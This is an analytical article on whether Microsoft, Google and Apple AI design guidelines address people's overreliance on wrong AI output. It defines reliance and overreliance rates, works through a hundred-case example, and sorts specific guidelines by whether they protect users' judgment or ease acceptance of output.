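# Do usability-oriented AI design guidelines address overreliance?

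## What counts as overreliance, and what do usability guidelines aim at?

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting AI output that is wrong. A doctor who follows a program's mistaken diagnosis overrelies on it, and so does a programmer who pastes in generated code with a security hole. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief without knowing that a language model had invented six of the cases in it. In the 1990s, psychologists who studied automation already used the terms misuse, for relying on a machine too much, and disuse, for ignoring a machine that would have helped.

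Companies and researchers publish guidelines for designing products that use AI. Many of these guidelines grew out of usability research, which studies how well people get things done with a product and values efficiency and satisfaction. But someone who accepts a wrong answer without checking it can still finish quickly and feel satisfied. This raises the question of whether such guidelines help people catch AI errors or make all output, right or wrong, easier to accept.

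### Reliance, trust and automation bias

Most researchers now use "reliance" on an AI system to mean adopting its output. Underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, quotes a stricter definition from Max Schemmer and colleagues, which requires a person to be able to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. This rules out appropriate reliance by luck. Someone who accepts every output while the system happens to make no mistakes meets the simpler definition, but hasn't shown that they can catch an error.

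In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) follow John Lee and Katrina See (2004) in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust calibration means matching this attitude to how reliable the system is. Romeo and Conti treat well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as the same thing. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) distinguish trust from reliance, arguing that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time limits, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect a decision.

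A small model makes it easier to see why they are right to do so. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a talk on lessons from research in human–computer interaction, treats the choice to rely as a comparison of two expected payoffs. Let Pm be the person's estimate of the chance that the model is right, Ph their estimate of the chance that they themselves are right, R the reward for a correct decision and L the loss from a wrong one. Then:

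EU(rely) = Pm × R − (1 − Pm) × L

EU(not rely) = Ph × R − (1 − Ph) × L

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (Pm − Ph) × (R + L). A person who reasons this way relies on the model whenever they think it is more likely to be right than they are. They would rely on a model they give a 60% chance of being right if they put their own chances at 50%, but not on one they give 90% if they put their own at 95%. Trust corresponds roughly to Pm, which is only one of the two probabilities being compared. The formula leaves out effort. A person who would need ten minutes to work out an answer has another reason to accept the model's, whatever they think of the system.

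Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when the other evidence is better. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies of it, describe two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion without checking it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Romeo and Conti define the bias itself as a form of overreliance, but it helps to separate the tendency from the act, since the act has other causes. A person may accept a wrong answer because they are in a hurry or lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with it. The distinction matters for design because a prompt to think harder might counter a bias but does little for someone who has no means of checking. The time and effort a person needs to find out whether an output is right is called the verification cost. Earlier reviews,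 which Romeo and Conti summarise, found that undue trust becomes more likely as automation gets harder to verify.

### What usability means and what a guideline is

The standard definition of usability comes from part 11 of ISO 9241, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals, in a particular setting, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the resources people spend, such as time and effort, relative to the results they get. Satisfaction is the extent to which a person's physical, mental and emotional responses to using the product meet their needs and expectations. ISO confirmed this edition in 2023, so it is still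 current.

Under a literal reading of the definition, overreliance is already a usability problem. If the goal is a correct diagnosis, a doctor who quickly and contentedly records a wrong one has not used the product effectively. ISO adds that usability is broader than ease of use, and that people may not realize they have made a use error, which it defines as an action (or a failure to act) whose result differs from what the manufacturer intended or the user expected. AI output fits this term a little awkwardly because ISO excludes system malfunctions from use errors, and it is debatable whether a confident wrong answer is a malfunction or an error the user makes by accepting it.

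Usability researchers have measured task time more often than the quality of what people produce. Hornbæk (2006), in *Current practice in measuring usability*, reviewed 180 studies from leading journals and conferences around the year 2000. Researchers timed how long people took to complete tasks in 57% of the studies. They neither measured effectiveness nor controlled for it in 22%, measured the quality of what people produced in 16%, and had experts judge the product in 4%. Quality is measured less often because a stopwatch or satisfaction questionnaire works on any task, while judging quality takes someone who knows what a good result looks like. The figures predate today's AI products, so they are evidence only about the habits of the field the guidelines came from.

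This might not matter if satisfied users were generally also accurate, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) cites a meta-analysis by Hornbæk and Law that found an average correlation of only about 0.2 among effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Sauro and Lewis then examined a large set of industrial usability tests and found strong correlations at the level of single tasks, according to *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021). Their result is reassuring for ordinary software, where a person who cannot find the checkout button knows it and is annoyed. It probably applies poorly to AI output, because a person who accepts a fluent wrong answer usually believes the task went well.

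A design guideline is a short piece of general advice about how a product should look or behave, for instance that an app should tell people what it can do. Hornbæk lists guidelines among the main products of usability research, along with methods for predicting problems and techniques for testing. Designers consult them when they sketch a screen, and developers when they build it. Evaluators also check interfaces for violations of them, a method called heuristic evaluation. Microsoft, Google and Apple each publish a set for AI products. Guidelines are voluntary, and a product team that adopts one still has to decide how to apply it and how to tell whether it worked. If the team judges by speed, satisfaction or how often people accept the AI's suggestions, it can follow good advice and still adjust the product in the wrong direction.

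### A hundred cases

Two rates describe how a person relies on an AI system:

overreliance rate = wrong outputs the person accepts ÷ all wrong outputs

underreliance rate = right outputs the person rejects ÷ all right outputs

Liao writes overreliance as the conditional probability P(agree with AI | AI incorrect) and underreliance as P(disagree with AI | AI correct). The denominator is the number of cases where the AI is incorrect for overreliance and correct for underreliance, and much of the confusion about reliance comes from ignoring this difference.

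Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Person A accepts every output. Person B, who uses a different interface, rejects and corrects 12 of the 20 wrong outputs, but also rejects 6 of the right ones and gets those cases wrong.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 80 | 74 |
| Right outputs rejected | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong outputs rejected and corrected | 0 | 12 |
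| Correct final decisions | 80 | 86 |
| Overreliance rate | 20/20 = 100% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 0/80 = 0% | 6/80 = 7.5% |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 82% |

A team that measured only the acceptance rate would rank A's interface higher, at 100% to B's 82%, even though B makes six more correct decisions. A is also very likely faster. The acceptance rate is appealing because software can log it without anyone knowing which outputs were right.

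Schoeffer and colleagues give the algebra behind the table. The AI's accuracy equals the right outputs that the person accepts plus the right outputs that the person rejects (74 + 6 for B). The final accuracy equals the right outputs accepted plus the wrong outputs rejected (74 + 12). Take one from the other and the right outputs accepted drop out:

final accuracy − AI accuracy = wrong outputs rejected − right outputs rejected

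For B the difference is 12 − 6 = 6. A person therefore improves on the AI exactly when more than half of their rejections are justified. B improves on it despite letting 40% of the errors through. Schoeffer and colleagues work with yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting a wrong answer automatically produces the right one. When there are more than two possible answers, B also has to correct the rejected outputs.

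We can infer very little about accuracy from an acceptance rate alone. B would have accepted 82% of the outputs whether all 18 rejections were of wrong outputs, for a score of 98, or of right ones, for a score of 62. In a more extreme example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, so their final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

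Accuracy alone can mislead as well. A hypothetical Person C, who is suspicious of the same AI, rejects 30 right outputs and 10 wrong ones, and so scores 60. If a redesign makes the AI more persuasive and C starts accepting everything, the score rises to 80, but C's overreliance rate doubles from 50% to 100%. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that in experiments on explanations, accuracy may rise only because people accept more of the AI's recommendations, right or wrong.

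### What a person would have answered alone

B accepted eight wrong outputs but might have given some of the same wrong answers without AI. To find out, many experimenters ask people to answer before seeing the AI's advice, then let them change their answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes. If the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and switching is overreliance. If the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the answer is incorrect self-reliance. If the person's first answer matched the AI's, researchers cannot infer reliance.

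Suppose B had already chosen the same wrong answer in five of the eight cases, and had begun with the right answer in the other three and in all 12 of the errors that B caught. B then began right in 15 of the cases in which the AI was wrong, kept the right answer in 12, and switched to the wrong one in three. Schemmer and colleagues call the share kept, here 80%, relative self-reliance. (A related measure, relative AI reliance, is the share of cases in which a person who began wrong switches to correct advice.) B's overreliance is therefore 40% of all 20 AI errors, but 20% of the 15 cases in which B began right. A hospital that wants to know how many AI errors reach its patients needs the first figure, while the second isolates the influence of the advice.

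Of the 22 papers Raees and Papangelis examined, ten used the simpler accounting, ten used Schemmer's, and two used a third scheme that tracks whether the technology's influence on a decision was beneficial or harmful. Even measures with the same name can be defined differently. Raees and Papangelis's formula for overreliance divides by all cases of initial disagreement, including those in which the AI was right, so a reader cannot compare percentages from two studies without checking the denominators.

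In 20 of the 22 papers, participants gave a first answer before seeing the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues have reservations about this design because people in many workplaces don't make a separate decision before the AI does, and because people may cling to their first guess. Making people decide first is also a cognitive forcing function, a kind of friction that designers add to make people think, so these experiments may well understate how much people overrely on a product that shows its answer at once.

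In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate following the AI too often or too seldom from following it about as often as one should but in the wrong cases. They measure both losses against an ideally rational decision-maker on the same task. Suppose the information on the screen is enough to identify every error, so that the ideal score is 100. A accepts everything, which limits the score to 80, so all 20 lost points come from accepting too much. B rejected 18 outputs and could have scored 98 at that rate, so only 2 of B's 14 lost points come from the rate of acceptance, and the other 12 come from failing to tell good output from bad. A warning that made B more cautious in general would address only the 2-point loss.

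Of the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure is enough to establish that people relied on the AI appropriately. Thirteen papers reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. This gap matters because someone who rejects all of the AI's advice has an overreliance rate of zero, so an interface that scares people away from the AI would get a perfect score in a study that counts only accepted errors.

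### Why a questionnaire cannot replace behaviour

Asking people how much they trust a system is easy, and experimenters often do it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) collected ratings and behaviour in the same experiment. One of their scales, relatedness to the AI, included questions about trust. People who scored higher on it made more accurate decisions (a correlation of 0.26) but also overrelied more (0.22). Both correlations would be expected if a warmer attitude led people to accept more of the AI's suggestions, right or wrong, and most of the suggestions were right. A high rating is therefore compatible with both good and bad use of the AI. The link with overreliance is also weak, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. People who enjoyed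 the task more also overrelied slightly more (0.1), which counts against treating enjoyment as a sign of good design.

Stated intentions have a similar weakness. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a dashboard with a chat assistant for industrial tasks, and measures reliance by how willing participants say they are to use the system for later decisions. This measure is reasonable for that comparison, since only the chat assistant uses AI, but it cannot show whether anyone accepted a wrong answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues for measuring objective performance and error recovery as well as confidence and trust. Ratings are still useful for finding out why people behaved as they did.

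Behaviour is harder to score when the AI writes text. The two rates assume that each output is right or wrong and that a person accepts or rejects it. With a chatbot, people edit a draft, keep one paragraph, or borrow only an idea. Liao also asks who an output has to be good for, since a job seeker may want a persuasive cover letter from a language model and an employer a truthful one. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging by outcomes, so that people overrely if they rely on the model and don't get the result they wanted. This definition works for tasks with no correct answer, but it also counts people who relied sensibly and were unlucky as overreliant. The group also suggests measuring how much of a draft survives into the final text and whether people open the sources a chatbot cites. For factual work, they list controlled studies with planted errors, where the experimenter can count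 how many false statements people accept.

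## What do the Microsoft, Google and Apple guidelines say about overreliance?

Google explicitly warns designers that people can trust an AI system too much. Microsoft's guidelines never mention overreliance, and Apple treats wrong output mainly as something that annoys people or makes them trust an app less. All three give some advice that would help people catch errors, but also some that makes output easier to accept whether or not it is correct.

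Microsoft, Google and Apple published their guidelines within weeks of one another, in May and June 2019. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed earlier recommendations into 18 short rules, which usability practitioners then tried out on consumer products. The *People + AI Guidebook* (Google PAIR, 2019), from Google's People + AI Research group, is far longer, with six chapters, worksheets and case studies. According to its front page, it was last updated in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. Apple's advice is part of the Human Interface Guidelines, a manual for people who design apps for its devices. The manual's change log, *What's new*, lists a page on generative AI that Apple added in June 2025 and expanded a year later. For the page on machine learning, the log lists only new artwork and minor edits for clarity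 since October 2023.

Overreliance is harder to prevent when output is wrong but looks right. A song that someone hates doesn't lead to overreliance, because they skip it. It is therefore useful to ask how each guideline would affect a person who has not yet noticed a mistake. Advice protects that person's judgment if it gives them a reason to check the output or makes checking easier. It encourages acceptance if it makes the output more persuasive or removes an occasion to think. Much of the advice could do either, depending on how a designer applies it.

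### Which risks the companies name

The Microsoft paper never uses the terms "overreliance" or "automation bias". Amershi and colleagues begin by saying that AI products behave inconsistently, which can confuse people, erode their confidence and lead them to abandon the technology. Psychologists of the 1990s would have called this abandonment disuse. The paper also mentions more serious harms, such as those that follow when a driver can't understand or control a semi-autonomous car. It notes that research on explanations aims to help people verify an AI's proposed actions before something dangerous happens, but neither point became a guideline of its own.

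Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that high-risk or heavily regulated fields, such as robot-assisted surgery and finance, may need specialised guidelines. They are right to, because their examples come from products such as music recommenders, shopping sites, step counters and phone keyboards. In most of these products, mistakes do little harm and users soon notice them. Guidelines written for such products would probably work poorly for a chatbot that drafts legal briefs.

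Google is much more explicit about overreliance. *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the Google PAIR guidebook, defines trust as a willingness to take a risk in the expectation of a benefit. It says that users "shouldn't trust the system completely", and that a good explanation should let them know when to go along with a prediction and when to use their own judgment. The chapter covers both "algorithm aversion", in which people are suspicious of software, and cases in which people trusted an AI system to do something it could not. These correspond closely to underreliance and overreliance, except that Google describes an attitude rather than the behaviour measured by the two rates. In one exercise, product teams place events on a spectrum from "No trust" to "Too much trust". A team might consider how trust changes when a running app recommends marathon training to someone who has never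 run more than three miles. The spectrum is an improvement on a satisfaction questionnaire, on which a higher score is always better.

Apple's *Machine learning* introduces the technology as a way to create experiences that people love and to help them "accomplish more with less effort". Apple doesn't distinguish effort worth saving from effort that people should still make, such as checking an answer. On its page about confidence values, Apple warns that poor results can annoy people and make them lose trust in a feature. People react this way only when they notice that a result is poor, so a designer who looks only for annoyance and lost trust will miss the errors that nobody notices.

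### Advice that helps people notice an error

Of Microsoft's 18 guidelines, G2, "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do," is the most protective against overreliance. According to its explanatory line, designers should help people understand how often the system may make mistakes. G2 began as part of an item on setting appropriate expectations. A later version referred to the "level of performance", and only the last revision mentioned mistakes.

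The examples are weaker than the rule. One tester cited a music service's phrase "we think you'll like" as a good application, and another cited a help page which explained that an email filter would improve with use. Neither tells anyone how often the system errs. (A third tester did mark a navigation app down for giving no indication of how accurate its arrival times were.)

Even an exact error rate doesn't show which outputs are wrong. If people learn that an AI is right 80% of the time and put their own chances at 60%, they should accept every output under the comparison of expected payoffs that Liao describes. In a hundred cases, they would accept all 20 errors, so their overreliance rate would be 100% even though their trust was perfectly calibrated. A general error rate helps people decide whether to use a system at all, but they need information about each output to reject the wrong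 ones.

G1, "Make clear what the system can do", may offer some protection too, because people who know what a system is for may be less inclined to use it for something else. But as worded, it doesn't cover what the system *cannot* do, so a list of features could satisfy it while encouraging people to expect too much. The testers' examples are mostly feature lists. One tester praised an activity tracker for displaying all the metrics it tracks, from steps to calories.

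Under G10, "Scope services when in doubt", a system that is uncertain about the user's goals should ask a question or do less. A phone keyboard does this when it offers three or four words and lets the person typing choose. Choosing takes at least a glance, so the person may notice a bad option. But G10 doesn't clearly apply when a chatbot understands what someone wants to know and still gives a false answer. Amershi and colleagues had earlier drafted two more direct items, on informing the user when to take control and on falling back to a human. They merged both into G10 as instances of it, and neither phrase appears in the final wording.

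Under G11, designers should give people access to an explanation of why the system behaved as it did. Testers liked a shopping site's "Why recommended" link and a navigation app that labelled its suggestion "Fastest Route". The label shows which criterion the app used, so a driver who would rather avoid the motorway can reject the suggestion. It doesn't help the driver check whether the route is the fastest. Explanations like these help people notice when a suggestion doesn't fit their goals more than when it is factually wrong, and they may make a mistaken suggestion seem well founded.

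Google's advice relates more closely to individual outputs. Google PAIR recommends telling people which data a system uses, so that they can recognise when they know something important that the system does not. The guidebook gives the example of a running app that suggests a route after 6pm and warns that its recommendations don't take street lights into account. PAIR contrasts this with a vague "Be careful on your evening run", which gives the runner nothing to check. With the specific warning, a runner who knows the street can tell in a second whether the route is lit, so verifying the suggestion takes almost no effort.

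The chapter also suggests that if someone enters an airport as their destination, a navigation app could tell them that its traffic data refreshes only once an hour, since missing a flight is worse than arriving late on an ordinary commute. An app that identifies plants could show sets of images on which it tends to make errors. In its summary, PAIR recommends prompting the user to check the output when confidence is low and the stakes are high. This is closer to an explicit verification step than anything in Microsoft's list, though the benefit PAIR gives there is that it can "bolster user trust".

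Apple describes a verification step in its own Photos app. When face recognition has high confidence, the app displays the pictures of a particular person. When confidence is lower, it asks the user to confirm who is in the pictures before it shows more. Anyone who knows the person can do this quickly. But because the app asks only when confidence is low, users aren't asked to check wrong matches made with high confidence. Apple anticipates part of this problem. It tells developers to verify that their confidence values correspond to the quality of the results, and advises against conveying confidence to people if they aren't sure that it does.

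### Dismissal, correction and the missing verification step

It is less clear whether Microsoft's G8, "Support efficient dismissal", addresses overreliance. It recommends making it easy to dismiss or ignore AI services that the user does not want. On a favourable reading, this helps users act on their own judgment. If accepting a suggestion takes one tap and refusing it takes five, people will accept some suggestions that they doubt. But G8 can also be read as doing nothing about overreliance, because someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to dismiss it.

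Both readings are right. Suppose a person sees 20 wrong outputs, notices five of the errors, and rejects only three because rejecting is a nuisance. Their overreliance rate is 17/20, or 85%. A redesign that reduces dismissal to a single tap might lead them to reject all five, which would lower the rate to 75%. Improving the button further can't lower the rate again, because the person hasn't noticed the other 15 errors. This limit on G8 hardly matters for a music service, where listeners recognise nearly every bad suggestion, but it matters a great deal for a summary of a contract that the reader hasn't read.

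The examples in the paper suggest that Amershi and colleagues had unwanted services in mind more than false claims. Testers praised a shopping panel that was easy to scroll past and a voice assistant that stopped listening when they said "nevermind". Good output is also easy to dismiss this way, so people who swipe suggestions away unread will reject some that were right, which raises their underreliance rate.

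G9, "Support efficient correction", has the same condition, since it covers editing and recovery "when the AI system is wrong". One tester could drag a pin on a map when an app had saved the wrong parking spot, which helps a driver who already knows where the car is. Another example also alerts the user to a possible error. A search engine corrects the spelling of a query, notes the change and offers one click back to the original, so the user can object before reading results for the wrong query. Apple's *Corrections* starts with a photo app that crops a picture badly, an error that is easy to see.

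G7, "Support efficient invocation", could instead increase overreliance. If an AI is easier to call up, people will probably use it more often and earlier, before they have formed a view of their own. At a 20% error rate, someone who accepts every answer takes in 40 errors from 200 consultations, compared with 20 from 100. They also take in twice as many right answers, so the guideline may still be good advice when the tool is more accurate than its user. But it doesn't protect users who can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

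None of the 18 guidelines explicitly recommends a verification step, although Amershi and colleagues cite earlier work by Donald Norman (1994) and Kristina Höök (2000) that recommended safeguards such as verification steps or limits on autonomy. Norman and Höök wanted to stop intelligent software from adapting or acting in ways its users did not want, so the step they had in mind was closer to asking users "Are you sure?" than to checking whether an answer is true. It would still have added a pause before the software's proposal took effect.

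It isn't clear why the confirmation step was dropped. The Microsoft team left out advice that concerned only the underlying model and kept to what an evaluator could observe in an interface. That rule doesn't explain the omission, because a confirmation step is easy to observe. G10 could be read generously to include one, since it allows a system to ask a question when in doubt, but only when the doubt is about what the user wants.

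### Trust as something to calibrate and something to build

Amershi and colleagues rejected "build trust" as a guideline because it was too vague to design for, but they expected the more specific guidelines they kept to help build trust.

After warning against over-trust, Google PAIR gives lengthy advice on how to establish trust, grow it, maintain it and regain it after an error. Much of this advice is sensible and has little to do with overreliance, such as being clear about privacy settings and letting people try a product with little commitment. Some of it would raise trust whether or not the product deserves it. PAIR suggests using a familiar appearance and pointing to third parties whom users already trust, to "jump-start initial trust". In its example, the running app first lists routes from the local parks department's website and later moves on to personalised routes. The department's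 routes may well be good, but the trust they create carries over to the app's own recommendations, which the department has never seen.

To maintain trust, PAIR advises teams to increase automation in small steps and under the user's guidance: "Automate more when trust is high, or risk of error is low." Low risk is a sound reason to automate more, but high trust alone is a risky one because overreliant users also have high trust. A team that inferred trust from acceptance would automate more for Person A in the earlier example, who let every error through, than for the more careful Person B. Replacing "or" with "and" would fix most of this problem. PAIR offers some protection elsewhere by recommending that people be able to give feedback as control shifts to the machine, and that control return fully to the user after errors with high-risk outcomes.

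The chapter also gives companies a reason to want calibrated users. PAIR concedes that telling people a prediction could be wrong may lower their trust in that prediction. But it argues that in the long term they may come to use or rely on the product or the company more, because they are less likely to over-trust it and be disappointed.

PAIR's argument is a shrewd way to win over a sales-minded manager, and more reliance isn't a bad result if the product is usually right. But people are disappointed only by errors they discover. A runner finds out within the hour that a recovery route was too hard. The lawyers who filed invented cases found out because a court was reading their brief, but many wrong summaries and diagnoses are never read that closely. The argument is therefore strongest for products whose mistakes soon come to light, where experience would correct over-trust to some extent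 anyway. Where mistakes stay hidden, a company can let people over-trust its product for years without disappointing them, so the commercial case for a warning is much weaker.

The guidebook's advice on testing also favours increasing trust. To find out whether a confidence display "increases trust and makes it easier for people to make decisions", PAIR suggests asking people how much they trust a recommendation, what would increase their trust in it, and how satisfied they are with the explanation. None of these sample questions depends on whether the recommendation was right, so a team could record a success even if every recommendation it showed to test users was wrong.

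Apple encourages developers to consider "attributions", short notes that explain where a result came from, such as "Because you've read mysteries" above a list of thrillers. Apple suggests four aims for them: to encourage people to change what they do in the app, to minimise the impact of mistakes, to help people build a mental model of the feature, and to promote trust over time. An attribution can also help someone reject a result. For example, a reader who bought those mysteries as a present will see why the thrillers are no use. Apple doesn't list this as an aim, however, and notes on its page about confidence that people may forgive low-quality results more readily when an attribution comes with them. That is harmless for book recommendations, but if the low-quality result is a drug dose, a note that makes people more forgiving makes the product more dangerous.

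Microsoft's G13, "Learn from user behavior", asks for a product that personalises itself by learning from people's actions over time. This makes a music service more accurate, because the listener's taste is the standard of correctness. But the accuracy of a factual answer doesn't depend on what the user likes. If someone accepts a wrong answer, the system may treat that as approval and offer more like it. Personalised output is also likely to agree with what people already think, which gives them less reason to check it.

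### What to show people about confidence

Google's section on managing influence over decisions addresses how people use AI advice more directly than any other part of the three documents. Google PAIR aims for a person and an AI to make better decisions together than either could alone, as when a doctor combines a diagnostic model's output with what they know of a patient's history.

Most of the section then deals with one tool, the display of model confidence. PAIR describes four forms:

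- a category such as high, medium or low
- a list of the most likely alternatives
- a number, usually a percentage
- a chart, such as a forecast with error bars

Google's PAIR guidebook advises caution with numeric confidence levels, because a novice may not know whether 80% is high or low for the task. It more readily recommends showing alternatives, especially when confidence is low. If an app suggests that a photo might show New York, Tokyo or Los Angeles, the user can see without any statistics that the app is uncertain, and has to decide between them. The guidebook also warns that confidence displays can distract or mislead, and advises teams to set aside plenty of time for testing them.

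Google's People + AI Guidebook gives two reasons for not showing a model's confidence. The first is that the display makes no difference to what people decide. The second appears in bold as "Showing confidence could create mistrust", which is confusing because the example that follows is about too much trust, where a misleadingly high figure leads people to accept a result blindly. A designer who reads only the bold text could conclude that a display has failed if it lowers trust, even though it is meant to lower trust when the output is wrong.

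Apple goes further in turning confidence into advice. It recommends that developers express confidence as a suggestion people can act on whenever possible, so an app that predicts prices would display "This is a good time to buy" instead of a percentage. Apple reasons that a "97% match" beside a song doesn't help anyone choose, while people readily understand a recommendation. This is good for usability, but it withholds the probability that people need to weigh the app's prediction against their own. Suppose a traveller is 70% confident that fares are about to fall. They should defer to the app if it is 95% sure that fares will rise, but not if it is only 55% sure, and the app could display the same suggestion in both cases. Apple does recommend showing numbers where people expect them, as in weather forecasts and polls. It also suggests labels such as "high chance" and "low chance", which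 keep some of the information.

When confidence is low, Apple's general advice is to show nothing. This is an effective way to reduce the harm from wrong output, but it doesn't reduce overreliance. Suppose the AI with 20 errors in 100 outputs withholds the 20 outputs it is least sure of, and 12 of those are wrong. The user now sees 80 outputs, of which eight are wrong. Someone who accepts everything now accepts eight errors instead of 20 with no extra effort, but misses eight right answers. Their overreliance rate is still 100%. Only one output in ten is now wrong, and the remaining errors are ones the model was confident about. People who see fewer errors may well become less alert to them.

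### Apple's advice on generative AI

Apple has begun to address wrong statements in fluent text, which need different handling from wrong suggestions in a list of songs. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers by two Apple staff, introduces the language model built into the company's operating systems. The model is small, with about three billion parameters, and the speakers openly discuss its mistakes. When asked for ten popular bagel flavours, it described a plain bagel as having lots of toppings. The speakers point out that this might be funny in a game about a bakery but would mislead people in an encyclopedia. Where facts are critical, as in a set of instructions, they advise developers not to risk misleading people with hallucinations (answers that the model has made up).

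This is a warning about overreliance, though it doesn't use the term, and nearly all of the remedies are for the developer to carry out. Apple tells developers to avoid using the model for facts, to write verified information into the prompt if they need facts, and to check outputs thoroughly whenever they write a new prompt. It also tells them to consider what could happen when people act on a response. For example, a generated recipe might contain nuts, so the app could display an allergy warning or let people set dietary restrictions that filter the recipes. The speakers compare the layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where a problem gets through only if the holes line up. The layers are the model's built-in guardrails, the developer's instructions to the model, careful handling of what users type, and safeguards specific to the app, but not checking by the user.

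A good argument for this division of labour is that one developer can check a prompt once on behalf of thousands of people, who would otherwise each have to check for themselves and probably wouldn't. It works best when an app sends the model much the same request every time. In an open-ended chat, nobody has checked the answer before a person receives it, so only that person can. The allergy warning has the same problem on a small scale. If it appears on every recipe, people know that nuts are possible but still have to find out which recipes contain them.

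According to the page's log, Apple added guidance to its generative AI page in June 2026 on letting people refine results, giving feedback while content is being generated, and choosing a type of model. Like Microsoft's G9, refining a result is most useful to someone who has already seen what is wrong with it.

### The advice sorted by its likely effect

The table below sorts the main guidelines by how they would probably help a person who has not noticed an error. The sorting is based on the guidelines' wording and the companies' own examples, and experimental results could change where any row belongs.

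| Likely effect | Company | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects judgment | Microsoft | G2: make clear how well the system works | People learn to expect mistakes, though not where |
| Protects judgment | Microsoft | G10: scope services when in doubt | People choose among options when their goal is unclear |
| Protects judgment | Google | Point out missing data | People get a specific thing to check |
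| Protects judgment | Google | Prompt a check when confidence is low and stakes are high | People pause before acting |
| Protects judgment | Google | Show several alternatives | Uncertainty is visible without statistics |
| Protects judgment | Apple | Ask for confirmation when confidence is lower | People verify doubtful matches |
| Could do either | Microsoft | G1: make clear what the system can do | A statement of scope, or a tour of features |
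| Could do either | Microsoft | G8 and G9: efficient dismissal and correction | Rejection is cheap, but only after someone sees the error |
| Could do either | Microsoft | G11: make clear why the system acted | Reasons can expose a mistake or dress it up |
| Could do either | Google | Show model confidence | Depends on its accuracy and on how people read it |
| Could do either | Apple | Add attributions | People can spot a mismatch, or forgive a poor result |
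| Could do either | Apple | Hide low-confidence results | Fewer errors appear, and the rest look more credible |
| Eases acceptance | Microsoft | G7: efficient invocation | People ask the AI sooner and more often |
| Eases acceptance | Microsoft | G13: learn from user behavior | Output fits past choices, including mistaken ones |
| Eases acceptance | Google | Use trusted third parties to start trust | Trust carries over to output they never vetted |
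| Eases acceptance | Google | Automate more when trust is high | Overreliant users lose the most oversight |
| Eases acceptance | Apple | Turn confidence into a suggestion | People can't see how sure the system is |

Most of the protective items take effect only when the model's confidence is low or when a designer knows in advance what the system lacks, as with the street lights. G2 is the only one that covers errors the model makes with high confidence and no designer foresaw, but it offers just a general reminder that mistakes happen.

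### How other researchers have read the guidelines

*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the first systematic comparison of the three sets, divides them into 194 statements and groups these by similarity into twelve categories: the value of AI, privacy, fairness, the training process, training data, errors, user feedback, expectations and mental models, explainability, multiple options, confidence, and calibration. None of the categories is devoted to overreliance. By contrast, *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024), developed at IBM, devotes one of its six principles to appropriate trust and reliance.

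In the last of Wright's categories, "calibration" means fitting a model to a particular user. The category contains six Apple guidelines, including advice to make the process quick and never to ask people to go through it twice. Google's "Help users calibrate their trust" is instead in the category for expectations and mental models. "Manage influence on user decisions", the Google section that deals most directly with reliance, is among the guidelines on using feedback. Apple's "Beware of confirmation bias" is under training data. A designer who used these categories to look up overreliance would have trouble finding the little guidance there is.

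A missing category is only modest evidence of neglect, because Wright and colleagues grouped similar statements, and a topic could appear throughout the guidebooks without forming a group. Their full list contains a few more relevant items. Google tells teams to "Diagnose errors that users don't perceive", which addresses the hard case but gives the task to the people who build the product. Apple warns developers never to rely on corrections to make up for low-quality results, which implies that easy correction is not enough. Seven of Microsoft's 18 guidelines, close to 40%, fall under expectations and mental models, a larger share than at either of the other companies. Microsoft's list therefore places considerable emphasis on helping people understand a system, though it never gives overreliance as the reason.

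Wright and colleagues also caution that a few very large companies control these guidelines and may have incentives to emphasise different things from everyone else. A company that profits when people use its AI probably benefits immediately from making the output easier to accept, while the benefit of adding a check against overreliance is slower and less certain.

More recently, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) compared the Google, Apple and Microsoft guidelines with twelve considerations for designing interfaces for people whose job is to catch AI errors. Faas and colleagues drew these considerations from workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. The participants first had 20 minutes to check the marks that an AI system had given to 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried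 to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They then designed better interfaces on paper.

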